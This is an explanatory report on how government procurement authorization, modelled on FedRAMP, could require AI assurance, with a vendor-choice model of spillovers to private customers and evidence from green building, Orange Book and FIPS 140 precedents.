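# Government procurement authorization as a way to require AI assurance

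## What is procurement authorization, and how does FedRAMP work?

Procurement authorization is an official approval that a product or supplier must have before government bodies may use it or buy from it. The best-known American example is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011 and lets many federal agencies rely on a single security assessment of a cloud service. Cloud services are software and computing power that a company runs in its own data centres and rents out over the internet. A similar approval for artificial intelligence would let the government refuse to use an AI system until its developer had produced evidence that the system was safe and secure. It is unclear whether developers would apply the same practices to the AI they sell to everyone else, or only to what they supply to the government.

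### Four ways to put a condition on an AI seller

A government can use a contract to require something of an AI company. For example, the company might promise to report security incidents within three days, and if it breaks the promise, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. Such a clause binds only the company that signed it. The company also usually gives no proof that it will keep the promise, so the agency finds out whether it does only after starting to rely on it.

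Authorization requires an official to review evidence and approve a system before anyone puts government data into it. A company without the approval has broken no law, but it cannot serve that government customer. Approval must come before use but not necessarily before purchase, so an agency may sign a contract for a system it cannot yet use. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification Memo* (July 2026) says that a cloud service must meet the department's security authorization requirements before it goes into operation, whether or not it held a FedRAMP certification when the department bought it.

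Agencies may also require every bidder to have an existing FedRAMP approval, but only where enough vendors hold one to compete or where an exception to the competition rules applies. Shalanda Young (2024), as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set that limit in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, known as memo M-24-15. The memo also requires agencies to write FedRAMP's requirements into the relevant contracts. The contract clause and the authorization have to work together because FedRAMP signs no contracts with cloud companies and has no legal power to enforce anything against them.

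Governments can also test AI models outside procurement. A developer gives a government body access to a model, and the body's staff test what the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. When testing is voluntary, a developer can decline it, and a bad result does not by itself stop the developer from releasing or selling the model.

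A licence is the most restrictive of these tools. The government forbids the sale of a product to anyone until a regulator approves it, as most countries do with medicines. A licence needs legislation, and it covers private customers from the start because a company that refuses the conditions cannot lawfully sell the product to anyone. Authorization for government use is much narrower. It is compulsory for the agency but optional for the seller, and it affects private customers only if the seller gives them the same product or runs the whole company to the same standard.

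### What counts as AI assurance

To authorize an AI system, an official needs AI assurance, which is evidence that the system and its developer meet stated safety and security claims. Where possible, someone other than the producer of the evidence has checked it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers definitions for the US Defense Department. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. An assurance claim is a statement in which the people concerned must have enough confidence. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that the claim is true.

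Suppose a developer claims that an intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's laptop cannot copy the weights of its best model. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.) A written company policy supports this claim a little. An access record showing that no ordinary employee's account can read the weights supports it more. A report from an outside security firm whose testers started from such a laptop and spent a month trying to reach the weights without success would support it even more. The assurance case then has to connect this evidence to the claim by explaining why the testers' failure is evidence that a more skilled attacker would also fail, and why the results of a test from last spring still apply after the company has moved to a new data centre.

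Kapusta and colleagues emphasize that concern about old tests. AI systems and their surroundings change after deployment, so a declaration of assurance should remain valid only as long as someone keeps checking. They ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the particular use, since no system can have zero risk. Their definition doesn't specify who examines the evidence, which is a large gap for a buyer because the seller has a strong incentive to present its own evidence favorably.

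FedRAMP checks much less than this. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of the programme, explained in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* that the process checks whether protections for federal data are in place and does not test whether the software works as intended. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice could therefore pass if it has the required data protections.

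### The law behind the programme

FedRAMP began as a White House policy. In a memo of 8 December 2011, the federal chief information officer told agencies to use FedRAMP-approved cloud services at every level of risk. The memo exempted private clouds that were housed in federal buildings and served a single organization, and it gave agencies two years from the programme's launch in June 2012 to bring existing services into compliance, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

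Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act placed FedRAMP within the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, created a FedRAMP Board of officials from several departments, and directed OMB to define the programme's scope. It also required agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

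Young's memo of July 2024 carried out that direction and rescinded the 2011 policy. FedRAMP now covers cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain unclassified federal information on an agency's behalf. It excludes search engines, social media, and systems that serve only one agency's operations and aren't offered as a shared service. The administration has changed since the memo was issued, but FedRAMP still publishes it as governing guidance in 2026.

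All of these rules bind agencies, and no cloud company has to apply for authorization. An agency that ignores the requirement faces consequences only if someone in government monitors compliance, and for a long time nobody did so closely. GAO found that nine agencies reported to OMB that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization in the first quarter of fiscal year 2023, while fourteen reported using only authorized ones. Officials at Veterans Affairs and the Treasury said that some services met needs particular to their agency and others predated FedRAMP. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not adequately monitored compliance even after GAO recommended in 2019 that it do so.

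### One cloud service goes through the process

Suppose a company sells a web-based tool for handling application forms, and a federal department wants to use it for benefits claims. The steps below follow FedRAMP's traditional route, Rev5, which the programme is now replacing with a faster process called 20x. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), a new set of rules becomes mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and Rev5 closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027.

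The company first needs a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to carry out the first review. Providers told GAO that finding one was difficult. To look more attractive to agencies, a company could pay an accredited private firm, called a third-party assessor, for a preliminary check. If FedRAMP's office accepted the firm's report, it listed the service as "FedRAMP Ready", a label it closed to new entrants in July 2026. A company could also once get provisional approval without a sponsor if a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA picked its service. Congress replaced that board in the 2022 Act. The company bears the commercial risk at this stage, since it may spend money and never find a sponsor.

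Under federal standards, a system's impact level depends on what would happen if its information leaked (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), or if it became unavailable (availability). The table below gives GAO's definitions of the levels and its count, by level, of 1,478 authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies in April 2023. The last column shows how FedRAMP matches the old levels to its new certification classes.

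| Impact level | Expected harm from a loss | Share of authorizations, April 2023 | Class under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 6.9% | B |
| Moderate | Serious | 75.8% | C |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 17.3% | D |

Benefit claims contain addresses, incomes and perhaps medical details, so the department would probably categorize its system as Moderate. Law enforcement, emergency services, financial and health systems are typically High. The company chooses the level at which it seeks approval, but only the agency can categorize its own system, because only the agency knows what information it will put there. FedRAMP has noted that agencies regularly use a service in systems with a higher or lower level than the service's approval, and it encourages them to do so.

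The level determines which controls apply. A control is a single safeguard or procedure, such as a rule for removing the accounts of departed staff or a requirement to keep logs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, and FedRAMP selects from it to make a baseline for each level, with adjustments for cloud services. The company pays to meet the requirements set by the FedRAMP Board, which can mean rebuilding part of its infrastructure. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told FedScoop that there are "hundreds and hundreds of controls" and that somebody has to be responsible for each.

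The company doesn't have to meet every security requirement itself. If it builds its tool on a larger provider's approved infrastructure, that provider is already responsible for guarding the buildings and maintaining the servers. AI developers have taken this route. FedScoop reported that OpenAI's models reached agencies through Microsoft's government cloud, and that Anthropic worked with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, when neither developer had its own authorization.

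The company then writes a system security plan. The plan defines the service's boundary, shows how data moves through the service, and describes what the company has done or plans to do to meet each control. The agency may review the plan before testing starts.

The company then hires a third-party assessor for the full assessment. Assessors need accreditation from a standards body, A2LA, and recognition from FedRAMP, but the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. The assessor draws up a test plan with the agency's input, tests whether the controls work, validates the results of vulnerability scans and tries to break in. FedRAMP guidance from 2020 told companies to make no changes to the system during testing, which would be difficult for companies that update their software every day. The assessor then reports its findings and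 makes a recommendation. The company responds with a "plan of action and milestones", a list of the remaining weaknesses with plans and dates for fixing them.

At this point the sponsoring agency has the security plan, the test plan, the assessor's report and the list of fixes. FedRAMP's *Authorization*, the programme's guide to the traditional route, describes a meeting where the assessor presents the results, the company explains its fixes, and the agency asks about anything unclear. The agency can have the company close gaps or the assessor test something it missed. The guide gives the example of an assessor who never checked whether federal data was encrypted. The agency spends its own staff time and money on all this.

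The review ends when an authorizing official, a senior figure with formal power to accept risk for the agency, signs an authorization to operate (ATO). The ATO is a decision that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular system and use, and the official may sign it while known weaknesses are still open. The agency then takes on the security risk, but only for its own use of the service. FedRAMP says a sponsor "is not a government-wide authorizing official".

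After the signature, FedRAMP's own reviewers, who are paid from the programme's federal budget, check that the package is complete and consistent. For example, a weakness in the assessor's report should also appear in the company's list of fixes. The reviewers may ask for clarification or technical repairs. FedRAMP's leadership then approves the package and changes the service's entry on a public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace, from "in process" to "certified" ("authorized" until 2026). The entry does not list prices. Agencies had asked for them, but FedRAMP dropped the idea after nearly all the industry comments raised concerns (FedRAMP, 2026).

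A second agency that finds the tool on the Marketplace can read the evidence without paying for it again, but it has more to do before it can use the tool. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* lists the remaining steps: the agency categorizes its own system, selects controls, checks that the features it wants fall inside the boundary the assessor examined, connects its own login system, tests the result and signs its own ATO. Each agency that uses the service should therefore have its own official who has accepted the risk.

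Many people in and around government have misunderstood what a FedRAMP authorization means. In a 2026 proposal to change the terminology, FedRAMP complained that companies mistook an authorization for permission to sell to every agency at once, and that some agency security officials adopted services without opening the documents because they believed FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing security for them. Because of this confusion, FedRAMP now grants a "certification" and leaves the word "authorization" to agencies.

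Once its service is approved, a company must undergo continuous monitoring for as long as the service is listed. It sends in scans and reports and pays for repeat assessments, and each agency customer reviews the results and decides whether the risk it accepted has changed. In M-24-15, Young wanted FedRAMP to monitor how a company manages changes to its service, without requiring approval for each change. FedRAMP provides a minimum level of monitoring and leaves the rest to the agencies. An agency that does not monitor a service must accept the resulting risk. The work has been divided this way since the programme began; a 2012 GSA page gave agencies "ultimate responsibility" for monitoring.

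FedRAMP's only real sanction is to revoke a company's certification. In the summer of 2026, it tested whether companies answered messages sent to their security contact address. Some did not, even after FedRAMP searched for other contacts and asked the companies' agency customers to help. FedRAMP (2026) gave those companies until 4 August to submit a plan for fixing the problem and said it would revoke their certifications the next day if they did not. The threat of revocation is serious for a company with large federal sales, but it depends on FedRAMP being willing to take a service away from the agencies that use it.

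### Does FedRAMP judge security, or only the paperwork?

People who have worked on FedRAMP disagree about whether a Marketplace listing is a judgment that the product is secure.

FedRAMP's current leadership takes the narrow view of its role. FedRAMP says that it does not determine whether a provider is "secure enough" for government use, and that its certification is meant to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Under the new classes, a Class D company supplies far more information and commits to heavier reporting than a Class B company, but it is not necessarily better protected. The sound argument for this approach is that a central office can't judge whether a service is secure enough without knowing its use. The same service might be safe enough for a calendar of public events but far too risky for the names of protected witnesses. Federal information security law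 also leaves the decision with agency heads, and the 2022 Act did not change that.

In M-24-15, by contrast, Young called for FedRAMP to be "an expert program", able to work out for itself whether cloud companies' security claims are true. She wanted it to review products rigorously and make companies fix weaknesses quickly. Agency officials would determine acceptable risk for their agency, and the FedRAMP director would determine it for anything that bears FedRAMP's name. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memo, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that when something goes wrong, the public does not expect FedRAMP to call itself "a paper-pusher". There is also a practical argument for his view, since ProPublica found that agencies often lack the people to review a package thoroughly. If FedRAMP does not judge the security either, everyone relies on the company's claims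 and on the assessor the company hired.

The rules give each side some support. The Act requires an agency to presume that the documented assessment is adequate for deciding on an ATO, which is a presumption about the evidence. But Young's memo also describes the security posture of the product itself as "presumptively adequate" for federal use. It is hard to see how an office could defend that description while declining to form a view on whether the product is secure, so Mill's position fits the text of the memo better.

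The dispute mattered in December 2024, when FedRAMP authorized GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data, although FedRAMP's own reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". According to ProPublica, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks in an attached report, but went ahead largely because agencies were already using the product. An office whose job is to judge security should presumably have refused. The narrow view doesn't justify the decision either, because it requires sufficient information, and the reviewers complained that Microsoft had not supplied proper, detailed documentation. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout.

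## When would a government purchasing condition change what every customer gets?

A spillover occurs when a condition on government sales gives other customers, such as banks or hospitals, a safer product. This happens when the seller finds it profitable to extend the required practice to them, or has no practical way to limit it to the government.

Governments have long used their contracts to change how companies behave. In *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, McCrudden (2004) called this "linkage" and wrote that it was popular in 19th-century Europe and North America, mainly as a way to address labour standards and unemployment. His book *Buying Social Justice* (2007) defends linkage as a legitimate and underused way to reduce discrimination. Economists often object that it is inefficient, and lawyers object on grounds of free competition and international economic law.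 Dunoff (2009) reviewed the book in *Linking International Markets and Global Justice* and asked whether a state should be free to do as a buyer what it could not lawfully do as a regulator.

A fair-wage clause succeeds once the contractor's workers get the wage. Spreading AI safety practices is more ambitious, because it has to help people outside the contract. *Procurement as AI Governance* (Ben Dor and Coglianese, 2021) describes purchasing standards as a kind of "soft law" that could encourage better practice across the industry, beyond the companies that sell to government. Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, concluded that procurement is the wrong regulator for digital technology and lacks the best tools for the job. Which view is right depends partly on how a practice would spread from a government contract to other customers.

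### How a practice could reach private customers

The simplest reason for a company to extend a government's purchasing condition to all its customers is that one product line costs less than two. Ben Dor and Coglianese suggested in *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that large contractors may find it more efficient to build all their AI systems to the same standard, including those that no government buys.

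The fullest theory of this effect comes from the study of European Union law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels Effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules in countries that don't require it. In an interview in *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) listed five conditions for it: a large market, a capable regulator, the will to set strict rules, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and production that is hard to divide between markets. The last condition matters most in her theory because it explains why companies apply some rules everywhere and others only where they must.

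Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asking how early in development a company would have to split its product. A company can easily show a notice at the start of a chatbot conversation to only some customers. If the change is to a model's initial training, however, the company would have to build and maintain two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", and it makes a single version much more attractive.

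They also thought that EU rules for various government uses of AI were less likely to spread, because the markets for those products tend to be regional. This objection is weaker for general-purpose models. Federal agencies most often buy AI systems as ordinary commercial software, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The government therefore often starts with much the same product as everyone else. But a company that already runs a separate government cloud has paid part of the cost of maintaining a separate government version, and can add a safeguard there without changing its commercial service.

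Private buyers may also copy the requirement. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). Section 508 requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. According to Tillipman, vendors had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and large companies began to demand the same documents. She says vendors then found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to keep two product lines. This account is plausible, though companies also had their own reasons to want disabled customers.

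Some buyers pass a government requirement on to their suppliers because their own contracts leave them little choice. For example, a consultancy that uses an AI model to process forms for a federal department may have to certify something about the model. It will then want the model's developer to promise the same thing. Tillipman notes that the Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI applies to subcontractors at every tier, and that a false certification can expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act. A developer can therefore face government terms without signing a government contract. Its other customers benefit only if it changes its standard product rather than writing a special agreement for the consultancy.

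A third route is that the condition creates tests and expertise that others can use. Someone has to turn "the model's weights are secure" into a list of tests, and someone has to learn to carry them out. Once a government requires the tests, firms have a reason to train assessors, and a private buyer can hire those assessors and use the same test plan. The developer can also reuse its documents. This makes it cheaper to extend the practice to other customers, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so unless a buyer asks.

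Government approval may attract customers who value careful AI development. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that some AI systems are probably "credence goods", whose quality customers can't judge even after using them. Customers will be reluctant to pay extra for care if they can't tell which developers are careful, and an approval they trust helps them tell. Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* makes the same argument about the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local public buyers, saying that a shared list of vendors would reduce vetting costs and give the listed companies an advantage over competitors.

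An approval is a poor signal if buyers misunderstand what it means, as some agency officials have with FedRAMP approvals. It may also cover only the version of a product sold to the government. A company could then advertise the approval to private customers while selling them a version no assessor has examined.

### A vendor's three choices

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the decision facing a company when the EU introduces a strict rule. It can leave the market, sell a separate version there, or sell the compliant version everywhere. A vendor has the same options when a government attaches a condition to its purchases. Five quantities are enough for a simple model:

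- *P* is the profit from government sales before the cost of the required practice.
- *G* is the cost of the practice on a version that only the government gets.
- *D* is the cost of keeping that version separate, including duplicate engineering, hosting and testing.
- *A* is the cost of the practice on everything the vendor sells, to government and private customers alike.
- *B* is the extra profit from private customers who value the practice. It is negative if they dislike it.

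A vendor that refuses the condition gains 0, because its private business stays the same. If it makes a separate version for the government, it gains *P* − *G* − *D*. If it adopts the practice for every customer, it gains *P* − *A* + *B*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that government sales would bring a company $50 million in profit before the cost of meeting the purchasing condition. Adopting the required practice only in a government version would cost $10 million, plus $35 million to keep that version separate, leaving $5 million (50 − 10 − 35). Adopting it for all customers would cost $30 million in total, leaving $20 million (50 − 30). If private customers don't care either way, the company makes more by adopting the practice for everyone.

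If the vendor already has a government cloud and separation costs only $5 million, it would earn $35 million from a separate government version and still $20 million from meeting the condition for every customer. It therefore chooses the separate version, and private customers get nothing from the condition. If government profit also falls to $8 million, the vendor would lose $7 million on the separate version and $22 million by meeting the condition for every customer, so it refuses the condition.

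A vendor does better to adopt the practice everywhere than to keep a separate government version when *A* − *G* − *B* is less than *D*. This means that the extra cost of extending the practice to private customers, minus what they will pay for it, is less than the cost of keeping two versions. The four routes all affect this comparison. Savings from a single product line make *D* large, assessors and shared standards lower *A*, and copied requirements and trusted approvals raise *B*. In the government cloud example, the vendor would extend the practice only if *B* exceeded $15 million.

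*P* does not appear in the comparison. A bigger government budget keeps the vendor from refusing the condition, but gives it no reason to sell one version instead of two. Arguments that the government can reshape the AI market because it spends so much therefore leave out a step. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), for example, cites the US military's $916 billion budget as a source of influence over suppliers. That spending can get suppliers to comply with a condition on what the military buys, but what their other customers receive depends on the cost of keeping a separate version for the government.

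The effect also depends on the kind of practice the condition requires. Siegmann and Anderljung note that digital products have high fixed costs and low distribution costs. A redesigned training process may therefore cost little more for a million customers than for one agency, which would make *A* only slightly larger than *G*. Human review of suspicious requests costs more with every customer, so it could make *A* many times larger than *G*.

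A small buyer such as a city may offer too little business for a vendor to change anything, and *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) refers to earlier findings that governments lack leverage over AI vendors. But if ten cities accept the same approval and each offers $8 million in business, the vendor weighs the cost of getting approved against $80 million. A scheme like FedRAMP can combine federal agencies' business in the same way, provided they don't each add requirements of their own.

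### Conditions on the product and conditions on the developer

The vendor in the second example built a separate version for the government and left the product unchanged for other customers. It could do this because the government had set a product-level condition, which applies only to what the government buys. Requirements to encrypt federal data or log agency staff's requests are product-level conditions.

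A developer-level condition applies to the whole company. For example, the government might require a developer to protect the weights of all its advanced models, or to report serious incidents wherever they occur. The developer can't meet such a condition by making a special edition for the government. Bradford makes a similar point about company mergers. A merger can't go ahead country by country, so the strictest authority's decision affects the whole deal.

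Without the middle option, the vendor compares *P* − *A* + *B* with 0. The table shows how this affects the examples and adds one more case. All figures are in $ million, with *G* = 10, *A* = 30 and *B* = 0.

| Government profit (*P*) | Cost of separation (*D*) | Separate version earns | Adopting everywhere earns | Choice under a product-level condition | Choice under a developer-level condition |
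|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 5 | 20 | Adopt everywhere | Adopt everywhere |
| 50 | 5 | 35 | 20 | Separate version | Adopt everywhere |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | −10 | Separate version | Refuse |
| 8 | 5 | −7 | −22 | Refuse | Refuse |

In the second row, the developer-level condition gives private customers a practice they would otherwise have missed. The third row shows the risk. The vendor would have supplied a safer version to the government, but under the developer-level condition it gives up government sales instead, and nobody gets the practice. With these costs, that happens whenever government profit is between $15 million and $30 million, so the case for procurement authorization depends heavily on actual federal AI revenue.

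Whether a condition is developer-level depends on its wording. A company can meet a requirement to "report incidents that affect federal systems" without telling its private customers anything. A requirement to "protect the weights of the model supplied to the agency" helps every customer if they all use the same weights, but a developer that trains a separate model for government can protect only that one. The condition also has to bind the developer. When an agency gets a model through a cloud provider or other reseller, a duty on the company that signs the contract may not apply to the developer.

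### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model assumes that a vendor knows what it will get for complying. In practice, a company may spend the money and never find an agency sponsor, or a new administration may drop the rule. If the vendor in the first example has only an even chance of getting the $50 million, adopting everywhere is worth 25 − 30, an expected loss of $5 million, and the vendor refuses. It would need at least a 60% chance to break even. A separate version needs only a 30% chance if separation costs $5 million. Uncertainty therefore pushes vendors toward the cheaper commitment, which is usually the one that leaves private customers out.

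Uncertainty matters less once companies have spent the money to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to keep following an early rule partly because they have already paid these fixed costs. A practice that is expensive to set up but cheap to run could therefore outlast the purchasing condition that prompted it, while one that needs a large staff every year probably would not.

Tillipman also distinguishes a "floor", which every bidder must meet, from a "discriminator", which only improves a bidder's chances. She argues that the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies respond before anyone announces a mandate. The numbers give some reason to doubt this. If a safety practice raises a vendor's chance of winning the $50 million from 40% to 60%, the practice is worth $10 million, which is less than the $15 million cost of even a cheap separate version. A preference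 this weak changes behavior only if companies expect it to become a requirement. Tillipman thinks they should expect this, and cites FedRAMP, which began as White House guidance and later became law.

A competitor that refuses the condition can sell to private customers without paying to meet it. If that competitor takes $25 million of the vendor's private profit, *B* becomes −25 and the $20 million gain in the first example becomes a $5 million loss. The vendor would then go back to a separate version, even at a separation cost of $35 million. Siegmann and Anderljung think spillovers are more likely where a few large companies dominate, because those companies can all adopt a rule together without any of them falling behind. Their example is Google and Facebook, which applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

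The same few companies can also resist together. If every capable developer refuses, the government may have to drop its condition, and each developer then gets the $50 million without paying to comply. A vendor that would earn $20 million by complying can expect to earn more by refusing if it thinks the government is more than 40% likely to give in. That likelihood falls sharply once one capable competitor accepts the terms.

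Refusal may also cost a company far more than the sale. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). The government also ordered its agencies to stop using the company's technology, but a court later temporarily blocked both measures. If a vendor expects refusal to cost it $30 million in other business, it will accept a developer-level condition even in the last row of the table, where complying loses $22 million. The government is then using a threat, which makes Dunoff's question about what a state may do as a buyer much harder to avoid.

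Tillipman observes that contractors rarely walk away from the government and instead lobby, comment and litigate over the terms. When the White House drafted a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models in 2026, the draft gave the government up to 90 days' access before wider release. After technology leaders objected, the president signed a version with 30 days. In the model, such bargaining lowers *A*, which makes a company more likely to adopt the practice everywhere. But it may lower *A* by weakening the practice, in which case more customers get a practice that protects them less.

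## Have earlier government purchasing rules changed industry practice?

The vendor-choice model predicts when a company would extend a government's condition to its private customers. This is hard to test because the company might have adopted the same practice for those customers anyway. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the condition, usually by looking at similar places or companies that it did not affect. A study of green buildings in California does this fairly well. The evidence from computer security, which is closer to AI, consists mostly of surveys, participants' recollections and counts of certificates.

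### Green buildings in California

By 2008, forty Californian cities had adopted green building rules. Most required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a certificate from the non-profit US Green Building Council. A building earns LEED points for features that range from bike racks to the clean-up of a polluted site. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied whether private developers in the same cities also registered more buildings for LEED. They left out seven cities whose rules also covered private buildings.

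The cities with these rules were larger, richer and better educated than the rest of California, and their residents cared more about the environment. Their private developers might have built greener offices even without the rules. Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted cities into ten bands by population and six by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental taste. They compared cities only within the same combination of bands, and dropped any combination that did not include both a city with a rule and a city without one. They also weighted the cities without a rule so that both groups had the same mix of population and Prius bands. For example, if a combination held two cities with a rule and ten without, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city.

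Matching left 26 cities with a purchasing rule and 180 without. The two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or the number of solar installations, even though Simcoe and Toffel had not matched on these. They repeated the matching for cities that had no rule but bordered a city that did. They also counted the architects, contractors and other professionals who had passed the LEED exam.

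| Outcome | Cities with a rule (26, against 180 controls) | Neighbouring cities (80, against 291 controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private LEED registrations for each year of the rule | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
| Extra LEED-accredited professionals for each year of the rule | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |
| Change in trend after the rule, compared with controls | Positive, but not statistically significant | Positive and statistically significant |

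The 30% figure compares a yearly increase with an eight-year total. Simcoe and Toffel divided the 2.1 extra registrations a year by 7.4, the average number of registrations per city over all eight years of data. At that yearly rate, a city that had the rule for three years would have about six more private green buildings registered than expected, which is a large effect.

The neighbouring cities help to rule out faster permits as an explanation. Officials in a city with a green building rule might quietly speed up permits for private developers who build green, but they have no say over permits in the next city, and the neighbours still had more LEED buildings than their own controls.

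Simcoe and Toffel also tested why the practice spread. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener tastes. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, it should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers face less competition. The study found neither pattern. Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that public buildings broke a deadlock by giving architects a reason to study for the LEED exam. Architects had not wanted to study for it until developers wanted green buildings, and developers had not wanted to commit to green buildings until local architects knew how to design them.

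To check this, they looked at cities without a rule and counted how many cities 25 to 50 miles away had one. A rule that far away should affect local developers only by increasing the number of trained professionals in the region. Where it did, private registrations rose, with about 2.7 times as many accredited professionals nearby leading to 0.56 more registered buildings. In a separate test, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. The deadlock explanation requires both effects, but they do not prove it. They built on Corts (2010), which found a similar effect with cars. When governments bought vehicles that could run on ethanol, local filling stations supplied more of the fuel.

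The before-and-after comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. Comparing each city with its own past removes lasting differences between cities, including unmeasured ones that matching can't remove. In the 26 cities with a rule, this comparison gave a positive result that could have been due to chance. Professionals in neighbouring cities were also gaining accreditation faster than those in the control cities before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest this was because public debate had started early, but the whole region may have been adopting greener building practices anyway.

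Simcoe and Toffel also warn against applying the result everywhere, because governments accounted for about a quarter of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was new, and private owners gained from it. Studies found that rents were 3–5% higher in certified buildings, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional LEED buildings did less harm to the environment.

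### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. *New vistas on info-system security* describes the scheme as starting with a bargain with industry. Companies would spend their own money developing secure operating systems, and the government would evaluate the systems for free. If a product passed, the company could sell it to the government without further qualification.

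The criteria ranked systems in classes. At C2, near the bottom, users could control who opened their files, and the system logged what each user did. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce "mandatory" controls, which label information by secrecy and stop programs from copying it to where people with a lower clearance could read it. The National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, expected vendors to start at C2, practise on B1 and then build highly secure systems at B2 and above. It assumed that commercial customers would want those systems too.

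*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the weak market for systems built to the criteria's higher security levels. Steven Lipner reviewed the criteria before their publication and later led Microsoft's work on secure software development, so he is well informed but not a detached observer. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. One was Multics, whose commercial history a 1991 National Academies report called discouraging. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting company. A trial of military email under mandatory controls had shown that people could hardly use it.

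The government then set a lower target in a 1987 policy, which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's table shows 20 evaluations completed in the seven years to 1990 and 56 in the next eight, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Most vendors submitted the same standard operating system they sold to private customers, so it became hard for an agency to buy one that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

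Lipner concludes that the C2 policy seems to have succeeded in getting products evaluated, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features without it. There is no comparison group, and there is reason to doubt the policy's effect because his figures show that evaluations at B1, which the policy did not require, rose in the same years. Part of the increase at both levels came from vendors who had several versions of one product evaluated. Computers were also moving onto networks at the time, which gave every buyer more reason to want logins and access controls.

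The evaluations changed vendors' work in less useful ways too. Evaluators demanded design documents that the C2 criteria did not mention, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use. By the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial products had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the scheme's American successor dropped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost. Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products.

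### Validated cryptography under FIPS 140

Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140) applies to cryptographic modules, the chips or software that encrypt data inside a larger product. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), the purpose is to promote validated modules and give federal agencies a measure of security for buying equipment. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active.

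These numbers show that vendors comply. Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft, which sell mainly to private customers, were among the companies with modules under review in November 2026. But this doesn't show that their private customers use the validated modules, or that those customers' encryption would be worse without the programme. Some products have a separate "FIPS mode" for customers who need validated cryptography, which lets vendors cheaply maintain a separate government version.

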